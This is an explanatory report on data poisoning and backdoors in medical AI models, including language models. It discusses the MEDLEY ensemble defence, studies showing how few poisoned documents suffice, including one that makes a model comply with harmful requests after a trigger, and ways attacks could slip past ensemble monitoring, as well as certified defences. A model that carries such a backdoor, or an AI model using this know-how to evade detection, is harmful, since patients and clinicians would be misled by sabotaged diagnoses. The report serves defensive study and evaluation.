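# Ensembles of diverse diagnostic AI models as a defence against poisoning, and human review of their disagreements

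## Data poisoning, model ensembles and human review: the background

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In a hospital, the model might read chest X-rays, grade biopsies or answer a doctor's questions about drugs, and poisoning might, for example, make it report a tumour as healthy tissue. Staff who rely on a single model have nothing to compare its answer with. One proposed defence is to run several different models on each case and send their disagreements to a clinician. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital version called MEDLEY. Whether the defence works depends on how far one attack spreads among the models, whether they err on the same cases, and how doctors handle the disagreements.

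### How a model learns, and what poisoning changes

A diagnostic image model is a network with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers train it on examples that already carry an answer, such as an X-ray that a radiologist labelled "pneumonia". The network computes a probability of pneumonia from the pixels, a formula called the loss measures how far that probability lies from the label, and the training program nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the loss. Over many examples, training looks for weights θ that make this average small:

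L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the network's prediction and ℓ the loss on that image. The formula treats a label planted by an attacker the same way as a genuine one. After some passes through the data, the developers freeze the weights and release the model.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way, except that the "label" is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of how it should respond. Attackers can poison the data used in either stage.

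Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its owner will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because it is misbehaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. This might be a phrase in a referral note or a faint pattern in a scan. Abtahi and colleagues also consider triggers that coincide with a patient's demographic group. The resulting errors would look like health disparities already known to hospitals, so nobody would suspect sabotage. Deep networks can behave this way because they can memorise poisoned samples without losing much accuracy on clean ones, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

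Ordinary validation can miss a backdoor. Developers hold back some cases during training, run the finished model on them and report summary figures such as sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the model catches. If the trigger is rare, the held-back cases may not contain it at all. Even if they do, the summary figure can hide the damage. If a test set has 1,000 cancers, an untampered model might catch 900 of them, including about nine of the 10 in patients who carry the trigger. A backdoor that makes the model miss all 10 lowers sensitivity only from 90% to 89.1%, and chance alone moves the figure by about that much between test sets of this size. Developers also often draw test cases from the same pool as the training cases. If the attacker tampered with that pool, some of the test labels are false too, and the errors caused by the backdoor count as correct.

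### How much poison it takes

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. This made large training sets seem protective, because even 0.1% of a very large one is more text than most attackers could plausibly plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

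The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks token by token. A gap of 50 between triggered and ordinary output already means visibly degraded text, and the backdoored models finished training with gaps above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

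Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the task. They planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and another, during fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The fine-tuned models also scored about as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks. They behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed a similar phrase would not have found the backdoor.

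One plausible reason for the near-constant number is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no examples that contradict the planted association.

The result has limits that matter for medicine. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and a subtle misdiagnosis may need more poisoned examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models go through. The largest model was small by current standards, and all the models were text models. For image models, Abtahi and colleagues collect earlier studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned images were enough in datasets of 10,000 to a million, but much of that work used standard collections of everyday photographs, and only some used medical scans.

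Alber, Yang and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York academic hospital, published the best-known medical experiment in *Nature Medicine* as *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to TechSpot, they started with The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used for training, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile held more than 14 million references to those topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write convincing medical misinformation, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material with it, and trained models on the altered copies. These models produced more falsehoods on the targeted topics and, less expectedly, more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

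When they lowered the share of misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions at the same dose. The two figures probably don't conflict, since the first is a share of all answers and the second is a rise over the normal level. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Versions fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored much like clean versions on three medical benchmarks.

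Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That is 160 times the number of documents in the Souly experiments, but the estimate assumes that the dose must grow with the training set, an assumption that Souly and colleagues undermined. However, Souly's team planted a made-up trigger phrase, which clean text never contradicts, while Alber's team planted medical falsehoods, which have to compete with many true statements about topics such as vaccines. Falsehoods may well need more documents for that reason. They also work without a trigger, so any doctor who asks about the topic may get the wrong answer, and other models have more chances to contradict it than they would with a backdoor.

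As its own remedy, the NYU group built a filter rather than an ensemble. The filter checks a model's statements against a database of vetted medical relationships. According to NYU Langone, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. Its precision was 81.3%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

### Whether it has happened

No case of anyone poisoning a clinical model in use has been publicly documented as of early December 2026. Abtahi and colleagues describe their attack scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". Abtahi also answered no when asked in Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) whether such attacks were currently happening in health care.

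The closest recent event to a poisoning attack on medical AI is a break-in reported in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) described how suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool researchers use to annotate medical images for training, and took full control of a university server. Someone with that access could in principle alter training labels, but there is no public evidence that these intruders did.

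The absence of cases is fairly weak evidence of safety, though. The effects of a good backdoor look like ordinary error, and Abtahi and colleagues guess, from expert judgement rather than actual incidents, that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months and sometimes years. Reporting channels are also new. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, extended its incident-reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

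People who work in health care find tampering plausible. For Chang, Liu and colleagues' *SoK*, a review of research on healthcare AI security, 106 US practitioners rated how feasible it would be for different groups to access or alter training data. Cybercriminals were rated highest at 5.14, followed by cloud providers at 4.92, healthcare practitioners at 4.78 and, much lower, patients at 2.19. Only one of the 106 was an IT administrator, so the ratings show what clinical and office staff find plausible more than what hospital systems would permit. Abtahi and colleagues see insiders as the main danger: technicians, data analysts and research coordinators whose ordinary jobs involve adding records.

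### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same case, so that a program or a person can combine or compare their answers. Each model in it is a member. Five copies of one model would be useless here, because a backdoor in one would be a backdoor in all, so everything depends on how the members differ. They can differ in four ways:

- Training data. If each member learned from a different hospital's archive, an attacker inside one hospital reaches one member.
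- Architecture, meaning the internal design or training method. This helps if an attack exploits a quirk of one design. It probably helps much less if all the designs learn from the same poisoned records. The 250 documents in the Souly experiments worked on models of four sizes, although all of them were transformers, the standard design for language models, so the experiments are only a partial test.
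- Provider, meaning the company or institution that built the model. A rogue employee at one company can't touch another company's model, but two companies may still have built on the same public dataset.
- Version date. A hospital can keep last year's model running beside this year's. If the poison arrived in between, the old version is clean. If it arrived earlier, both versions carry it.

The system needs a rule for what to do once its members have answered. Under majority vote, it gives the answer that most members gave. Under abstention, it gives no answer. Under deferral, it passes the case to a human to decide.

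The rule for combining the models' answers determines how many of them an attacker must corrupt. In an ensemble of five models making a yes-or-no diagnosis, three corrupted models can win a majority vote. A rule that defers to a clinician on any disagreement is much harder to beat, because a wrong diagnosis gets through only if all five models give it. However, this rule also produces false alarms. Suppose three clean models each err on 5% of cases, independently of each other. All three are wrong together on only 1 case in 8,000, but they disagree on about 14% of cases even without an attack. A department that reads 1,000 scans a day would send about 140 of them to a clinician, and any poisoned case the rule caught would be mixed in with these false alarms.

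### What has to be true for the defence to work

Abtahi and colleagues argue that an attack on one dataset or architecture "affects only a subset of ensemble members, generating detectable disagreement". Clinicians then review the disagreement. This defence depends on three claims and fails if any of them is false.

1. The attacker must corrupt several members.
2. A corrupted member will visibly disagree with the rest.
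3. The human who sees the disagreement will decide correctly.

The claim that several members are harder to corrupt than one depends mostly on access. If 250 documents are enough to poison one model, then 1,250 are enough for five, and writing the extra documents is easy. Having to get into five separate collections of data, however, could stop an attacker. That obstacle disappears if the members have a shared source (data, a base model or a document store on which several of them depend), because tampering with it once affects them all. Where the training data are separate, mathematicians can sometimes provide a poisoning certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless someone alters more than a stated number of training records.

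For a corrupted model's error to show up as disagreement, most members must be clean, and the clean members must be right on the case it gets wrong. But models often get the same difficult scans wrong. Error correlation is the degree to which two models err on the same cases, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). At a correlation of 1, the three models in the example above would all be wrong on 1 case in 20 instead of 1 in 8,000, and they would never disagree about it. In a synchronized failure, every member gives the same wrong answer, whether because of poisoning or a shared weakness, so the case does not reach the clinician.

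Of the claims behind this defence, the one about the human reviewer has received the least attention in computer-security research. A clinician who opens a flagged case sees, for example, four models reporting a benign nodule and one reporting cancer. The dissenting model may be poisoned, it may be the only clean one, or the nodule may be hard to read. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, would make the clinician more likely to side with the four. Hospitals have long experience with disagreements between two human readers, which they often settle by arbitration, in which a further reader or a panel decides. However, arbitrators don't normally have to consider whether one of the readers has been sabotaged.

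## The MEDLEY proposal: detecting a poisoned clinical model by its disagreement with others

MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity) was originally designed to make use of biased models. In *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026) argue that developers will never remove all bias from medical AI, and that a doctor learns more from seeing several biased opinions side by side than from one averaged answer. They compare the system to a tumour board, a meeting where specialists from different fields discuss the same cancer patient. The first version of the paper, posted under the same title (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025), did not mention poisoning. The proposal to use MEDLEY against poisoning came a few months later, and some features of the original design are poorly suited to that purpose.

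### How the system handles one case

The pipeline has three stages. First, every model receives the same information about the patient and answers separately, while the system records each model's architecture, training origin and version. In the team's demonstrator, each answer is a list of candidate diagnoses with confidence scores. Second, a program calculates the share of models that named each diagnosis. A diagnosis counts as primary if at least 30% of the models named it, as alternative at 10% to 29%, and as minority below that. Third, the clinician receives all three groups, with notes on which models gave each diagnosis and those models' backgrounds.

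Abtahi and colleagues keep the losing answers that a conventional ensemble would discard, because one of them may be right. They illustrate this with an invented patient, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, fatigue and a fever that comes and goes. Four language models each give a different diagnosis: viral myocarditis, pericarditis, an anxiety disorder, and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease more common in people from that region. The system's summary points to an inflammatory heart problem but still shows familial Mediterranean fever, so the doctor can order a genetic test.

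The same example shows why the display is hard to use against an attacker. A model with a backdoor aimed at Middle Eastern patients might well diagnose this man's chest pain as "anxiety disorder". On the screen, that would look just like an unusual diagnosis from an unpoisoned model. The doctor should welcome disagreement from an unpoisoned model, but has little evidence for distinguishing it from the effect of a backdoor.

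Thirty diagnoses for every patient would also overwhelm most doctors, so Abtahi and colleagues would hide most of them by default. The clinician would see only the consensus finding and a summary indicator of uncertainty, but could open the other diagnoses. They also suggest running the full ensemble on complex cases and a single model on routine ones to reduce computing costs.

Both ideas make sense for a second-opinion tool, but they weaken a poisoning detector. If one of 31 models is poisoned and the other 30 agree, the result is a high-consensus case, which the display simplifies. The patient gets the right diagnosis, but nobody notices the poisoned model. Running a single model on routine cases is worse. A backdoor that makes a model report a clear scan also makes the case look routine, so the hospital might never run the other models on it.

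### The demonstrator

The team gave 12 invented text cases to more than 30 general-purpose language models. They used no patient data and measured agreement between the models, not diagnostic accuracy. Agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48%, for dementia with Lewy bodies, to 95%. For IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, 53% of the models agreed on the leading diagnosis and the ensemble produced 58 alternatives, including some that the team calls implausible. No clinician would work through 58 alternatives, and a planted diagnosis could go unnoticed among them.

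Abtahi and colleagues report that cases with lower agreement had longer lists of diagnoses. Cases with less than 60% consensus had 32 different diagnoses on average, compared with four for cases above 80%. However, only two cases fell below 60%. The IgA nephropathy case had 59 diagnoses in all and the Lewy body case had four, so the average is far from both.

In six of the 12 cases in the same results, the consensus diagnosis is not the disease that the case is named after. In the sarcoidosis case, 95% of the models settled on congestive heart failure. In the case of Wilson's disease, an inherited build-up of copper that can cause psychiatric symptoms, 90% settled on post-traumatic stress disorder. The mismatch may be an artefact of how the table was filled in, since each of the six rows also carries the diagnostic code of the named disease. But consensus averaged 86% in these six cases and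 63% in the other six, so if the table is accurate, the models agreed more strongly when they missed the underlying disease. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), an interview about the paper, Abtahi says that agreement among independent models "carries genuine evidential weight". These cases are at least a reason to check that claim before relying on it.

It's also unclear how independent the models were. The website for Karolinska Institutet's *MEDLEY* demonstrator lists 31 models, including six from Google and five from OpenAI. One is Perplexity's version of Llama, and two more are Meta's own Llama models. Another, Dolphin Mixtral, builds on a model from Mistral, which has three other entries. The researchers had no documentation of the models' training data, so they inferred the models' character from release dates, sizes and countries of origin. Country was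 a poor guide, since European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever 2.0 times per model in the relevant case and American models 5.6 times.

The 30% threshold makes it easier for an attacker to add a false diagnosis than to remove a true one. Ten poisoned models out of the 31 are enough to put a false diagnosis among the primary findings, and Google and OpenAI together supply 11. Removing a true diagnosis from that group takes at least 22 poisoned models if every clean model names it.

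A single language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by default, writes the combined report from all the answers, so a backdoor in that model could distort the report even if all the other models were clean. A hospital could reduce this risk by having ordinary software count the answers and show the raw tallies.

### Disagreement as an alarm

In their threat analysis for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, published in January 2026, Abtahi and colleagues propose using MEDLEY to detect poisoning. Their starting point is that models will disagree without any attack, much as radiologists on expert panels disagree about 3% to 5% of cases. A hospital would therefore record its models' normal rate of disagreement and look for statistically significant departures from it. The authors expect an attack to leave three signatures:

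- Disagreement jumps in one demographic group, for example among elderly women, while it stays level elsewhere.
- Disagreement bunches in time in a way that natural drift would not produce. Drift is the gradual loss of fit between a model and its patients as equipment, populations and medical practice change.
- Disagreement gathers at one decision boundary, such as the line between "pneumonia" and "clear", instead of spreading across all the difficult cases.

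Each signature can also appear without poisoning. Ordinary bias produces the first, a new scanner can produce the second, and the third may only mean that the diagnosis is hard to make. All three depend on the hospital having measured its baseline before the attack. If a model was already poisoned when the hospital installed it, the baseline includes its extra disagreements, so the hospital sees no increase.

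The 3% to 5% figure is for people, and models may disagree much more. In the demonstrator by Abtahi and colleagues, 10 of the 22 models joined the consensus less than 30% of the time. Those were deliberately puzzling text cases, so chest X-ray models would surely agree more often. Still, nobody has measured the baseline disagreement rate for the kind of mixed ensemble proposed, and the method is very sensitive to that rate.

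The threat analysis also combines two kinds of human review. In one passage, the system flags cases for human review when models disagree. In another, clinicians learn to recognise suspicious patterns "rather than investigating individual disagreements", which keeps the number of alerts down. Reviewing individual cases can protect the current patient, while watching for patterns can expose the attack only after the system has handled enough patients for a pattern to form.

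### Comparing versions and vendors

A change in disagreement could also mean that medical practice has changed. To distinguish this from poisoning, Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the current version of a model with both its predecessors and other vendors' models. They interpret the first two patterns below, and the interpretations of the last two follow from the same logic.

| What the hospital observes | Intended reading | What else could cause it |
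|---|---|---|
| One vendor's new model disagrees with its own older versions and with the other vendors | Something is wrong with that vendor's model | A harmless bug, or an improvement that the other vendors have not made yet |
| All vendors' new models agree with each other but not with the older versions | Legitimate change, such as a new guideline | Poison in a source that all the vendors use |
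| One vendor's model disagrees with the others but matches its own older versions | A long-standing difference between vendors | Poison older than the oldest version kept |
| All models agree, old and new | Nothing is wrong | Poison in a shared source, from before the oldest version |

The second row shows the scheme's weakest point. If someone poisons a public dataset and every vendor retrains on it, all the new models change together, and the hospital would mistake the attack for progress. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the threat analysis, states that poisoning through training data shared across vendors "would evade detection". The journal version omits that sentence and describes architectural diversity as "robust protection". The preprint was more accurate, since different architectures can still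 learn from the same tampered records.

### Three of the eight scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues apply the idea to eight hypothetical attacks. It best suits the attack on a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and is regularly retrained on the hospital's own images. An insider with access to the image archive adds 250 to 300 tampered images to a training set of a million, and the next version misses pneumonia in certain demographic groups. The proposed defence runs the current version alongside the previous two and other vendors' models. Radiologists then review the cases in which the current version disagrees with the older ones in a particular group.

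This could work, but the comparison across versions has a time limit. If the hospital retrains every three months, the third poisoned version arrives six months after the first, and from then on all three versions in the comparison are poisoned and agree with each other. Six months is only the low end of the 6 to 12 months that the MEDLEY proposal estimates for detection. A hospital could keep one old version running for years, but it would disagree with the current one more and more often for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Comparison with other vendors' models has no such time limit, so it is probably the more valuable half of this defence.

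In the supply-chain scenario, someone poisons a foundation model, a large general model that other developers adapt to particular tasks, inside the company that makes it. Between 50 and 200 institutions then inherit the backdoor. The proposed defence is to run foundation models from several vendors as an ensemble and have staff look for one vendor's product that disagrees with the rest. This only helps if the products are built on different foundation models. Abtahi and colleagues note that even models developed inside a hospital often start from someone else's pretrained model. A hospital that buys from three vendors may have three adaptations of one poisoned model, and to find out, it would need each vendor to disclose its base model.

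MEDLEY looks least useful in the scenario of fake patients. Recruited people visit clinics with scripted symptoms, AI note-taking software enters their stories into the health record, and the hospital later trains its models on those records. All models trained on that hospital's records would learn the same falsehoods. The proposed countermeasure therefore relies more on checking data than on comparing diagnoses. Before retraining begins, record analysts would look for coordinated entries and unusually uniform language. Privacy law makes it harder to compare patients' records in this way, although the authors describe the difficulties as operational hurdles that a hospital could overcome. They have low confidence in the scenario and say it has no precedent.

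MEDLEY is still at an early stage. The paper labels every MEDLEY configuration in its table of scenarios "unvalidated" and adds that nobody has assessed the computing costs or clinical feasibility. A separate table that matches defences to attacks lists MEDLEY once, as a secondary defence for medical imaging. The primary defence there is to check incoming data and search it for spectral signatures, which are statistical traces that poisoned examples can leave inside a trained network. For the supply-chain attack, the paper relies on tracking where a model came from and testing it before use.

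This is hard to reconcile with the Karolinska interview, in which Abtahi says that MEDLEY's architecture "provides an inherent defense" and that a poisoned model "will suddenly disagree with the rest". The table is the better guide to how far the idea can currently be relied on.

### How visible would an attack be?

Nobody has run the detector on a poisoned clinical model, but simple statistics give an idea of what it could detect. Suppose a radiology department runs 10,000 examinations a month through its ensemble, and the models normally disagree on 4% of them. Twenty patients a month carry the trigger. The backdoor works on 14 of them (70%, near the low end of the 65% to 95% success rates that Abtahi and colleagues list for image models). The clean models get those 14 cases right, so each one produces a disagreement.

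If cases are independent, the monthly number of disagreements among n examinations varies by chance with a standard deviation of

σ = √(n × p × (1 − p))

where p is the normal rate of disagreement. For the whole department, the expected number is 400 and σ is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 19.6. The 14 extra disagreements move the total by only 0.7 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a total of 414 or more in about one month out of four, so nobody would look twice.

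The attack is much easier to detect if all 20 patients belong to one subgroup of 200, for example women over 75 of a particular ethnic background. The expected number of disagreements there is 8 and σ is about 2.8, so the same 14 cases are a shift of about five standard deviations. A count of 22 or more would occur by chance in about two months out of 100,000. This is the best argument for the first of the three signatures, because it shows that an attack on a small group can be obvious within that group even when it doesn't show up in the total.

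However, the department doesn't know in advance which group to watch, so it has to watch many, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose it divides its 10,000 examinations into 50 subgroups of 200. An alarm set at two standard deviations above normal, or 14 disagreements in a subgroup, would go off by chance between one and two times a month. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations, or 17 disagreements, would cut this to about two false alarms a year and still catch the attack in 98% of months.

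Fifty subgroups may not be enough, because the attacker's target might only appear when the department combines age, sex, ethnicity, scanner and referring clinic. With 2,000 overlapping subgroups of about 200 patients each, an alarm set at 17 disagreements would go off by chance about six times a month. To return to one or two false alarms a year, the department would have to raise the threshold to 21. Detection would then take longer, but the department would still catch the attack within one month about 62% of the time and within two months about 85% of the time.

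Other problems look more serious, including the baseline rate of disagreement. The three clean models in the earlier example disagreed on about 14% of cases. At that rate, the shift in the subgroup falls from about 5 standard deviations to 2.5, which is too small to pick out from hundreds of subgroups in a single month. Running the ensemble on only a tenth of the examinations to save money would reduce the shift even more, from about 5 standard deviations to about 1.6.

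The trigger may also be unrelated to any group that the hospital records. If it is a phrase in a referral note or a faint mark on the image, the 14 cases scatter across the 50 subgroups and no subgroup stands out. The department could still wait for the total number of disagreements to reveal the attack. The excess is 0.7 standard deviations after one month and grows with the square root of time, so it would take about 18 months to reach three. Over such a period, drift would probably hide the attack, because a rise in normal disagreement from 4% to 4.14% would look the same.

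Hospitals could detect a supply-chain attack sooner by pooling their data. If 25 similar hospitals used the same poisoned model and combined their disagreement counts, the total would shift by 3.5 standard deviations in the first month. They would need to share only these counts, which should raise fewer privacy problems than sharing patient records. But cases within a hospital are not independent, since one badly calibrated scanner can cause a run of disagreements. Real counts therefore vary more than the formula predicts, so alarms would be less reliable than these figures suggest.

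A true alarm should be fairly easy to investigate. The affected subgroup would contain about 21 disagreements, and 14 of them would involve the same model missing the same disease. A radiologist who reread those images would probably notice the pattern. That would be too late for some of those 14 patients, unless the department had also been reviewing every disagreement as it arose. Doing so would require about 414 reviews a month, of which 3% would concern poisoned cases.

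### What EU law requires

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests of resistance to poisoning before a medical AI product goes on sale. They write that the EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation "lack specific requirements for adversarial testing" of AI-enabled devices. This is only partly true of the AI Act. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, and the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data and model poisoning among the attacks that developers must take measures to prevent. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the underlying duty as resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance".

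The Act therefore addresses poisoning specifically but doesn't prescribe a test. A developer must take measures against poisoning "where appropriate", and Article 15 sets no number of tampered records that a model must withstand. Instead, the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in these provisions. It is unclear whether the phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers the attackers who worry Abtahi and colleagues most, since they are hospital staff authorised to add records.

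The provision may have been missed because the source cited for the AI Act is a European Parliament web page from 2023, the year before the Act became law. Yet the preprint's own diagram of defences lists Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

The duty does not apply yet. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. Medical devices belong to the second group, and Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify them, confirms that the Act's requirements will apply directly to these devices.

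The device industry had lobbied against this. MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the EU to put the AI requirements into the existing device rules, so that manufacturers would have a single set to follow. It may still get much of what it wanted, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. If the proposal passes, protection against poisoning will depend on how much of Article 15 lawmakers carry over into them.

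## Ensembles trained on separate data: how many poisoned records they can withstand

Nobody can calculate how many poisoned records MEDLEY would withstand, because most of its models come from companies that don't disclose their training data. A hospital that trains each model in an ensemble itself, on separate records, can sometimes prove that a diagnosis would withstand a certain number of poisoned records. Computer scientists have worked on these proofs, called poisoning certificates, since about 2020, mostly with pictures of handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects.

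### One record, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the basic method, known as DPA, which splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. To assign a record to a part, a program computes a number from the record, called a hash, for example by adding up the pixel values of an image. It then divides the hash by the number of parts, and the remainder gives the part. With 20 parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 1,047 goes into part 7. The ensemble decides new cases by majority vote.

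The hash must depend only on the record itself. If the program instead assigned records to parts in turn, an attacker who inserted one record at the top would shift all the others and change every part. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records and fix the random numbers used in training.

Under these conditions, inserting or deleting one record changes one part, and so at most one vote. Let V1 be the number of votes for the winning answer and V2 the number for the runner-up. The most an attacker can do with one record is turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After k such changes, the lead is still at least V1 − V2 − 2k. The winner is safe as long as this is at least 1, so the condition is

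V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1

If 20 models vote 15 to 5, the lead is 10 and the largest k that satisfies the condition is 4. A fifth changed vote could produce a 10–10 tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. A vote of 11 to 9 gives k = 0, and even a unanimous vote gives only k = 9.

In this formula, k counts insertions and deletions. Altering an existing record counts as one of each, because its hash may change and move it to another part. A 15–5 vote therefore withstands only two such alterations. If the attacker can change labels but not images, the program can assign records to parts by the image alone, so each false label affects only one vote.

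The certificate doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. It also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a clean ensemble by itself. It works even on data that someone has already poisoned. If the attacker changed no more than k records, the ensemble's answer is the one it would have given without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, since clean models make mistakes.

Each case has its own value of k, so a hospital could accept the diagnoses with a large k and send those with a small k to a clinician for review.

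### The first certificates

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles. The last column below shows how many insertions or deletions the ensemble could provably withstand while still classifying half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate |
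|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On the digits, members trained on only 20 images each were right about half the time, but the ensemble was right on 93% of cases. More members also allow larger certificates, because k cannot exceed half the number of members. On the photographs, training on smaller parts made the members so weak that the certificates shrank. With 1,000 parts, the ensemble was wrong on more than half of the test images, so it had no median certificate.

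Diagnosing a chest X-ray is surely harder than reading a digit, so the figure of nine is probably the better guide for medicine. Nine is far below the 250 to 300 images the insider adds in the MEDLEY team's chest X-ray scenario. Certifying a diagnosis against 300 added images would require a lead of 601 votes for the winning answer. If 80% of the members typically vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the ensemble would need about 1,000 members. The scenario has a million training images, so each member would get about 1,000. That might be enough to learn a common finding, but the hospital would have to run 1,000 models on every scan.

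Later work has moderately improved the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several members. A poisoned record then reaches several members, but they make up the same share of a larger ensemble. The program can look at how those members voted, and if some of them already favoured the runner-up, the attacker gains less by corrupting them. On CIFAR-10, the share of test images that the ensemble classified correctly and could certify against 10 changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this took 1,600 members instead of 50.

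*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the voting rule instead. After the first vote, all members choose between the two leading answers, so members that first voted for other answers still affect the result. Using this rule with a boosted version of DPA improved on the previous best certificates by around 12% to 27%. It would help with a long list of possible diagnoses but not with a yes-or-no question, where the second round would only repeat the first.

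### Certificates for written answers

DPA certifies a single choice, such as "pneumonia" or "clear", but a language model makes hundreds of choices in a row. It picks each token based on the tokens before it, so an attacker who changes the third word of a report may change every word that follows. Also, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 100-token report has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) proposed a way to certify such text.

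They call an answer stable against k changes to the training data if no attacker could use k changes to alter any token in it. They call it valid against k changes if no attacker could use them to make the ensemble produce a particular harmful phrase. For most medical purposes stability is stricter than necessary, because many changes of wording are harmless.

For example, 20 members might vote on the next word after "The mass looks". Twelve choose "malignant", five "cancerous", three "suspicious" and none "benign". By the DPA formula, the lead of seven withstands three changed votes. A fourth could make "cancerous" win by 9 votes to 8, which would make no difference to the patient. The dangerous outcome is "benign", which is much harder to reach because it starts with no votes.

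Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), calculates how much harder. It works out the cheapest attack in favour of the harmful word:

1. Take votes from the leading word and give them to the harmful one.
2. If the leader drops level with the runner-up before the harmful word has won, take votes from both of them, then from the top three, and so on.
3. Stop when the harmful word can win, and count the votes moved.

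In the example, moving six votes produces a 6–6 tie between "malignant" and "benign", and moving a seventh makes "benign" win outright. An attacker therefore cannot get "benign" with five changes, although four are enough to alter the wording. To certify a longer phrase, the program gives every member the beginning of the harmful phrase and repeats the calculation for each following token.

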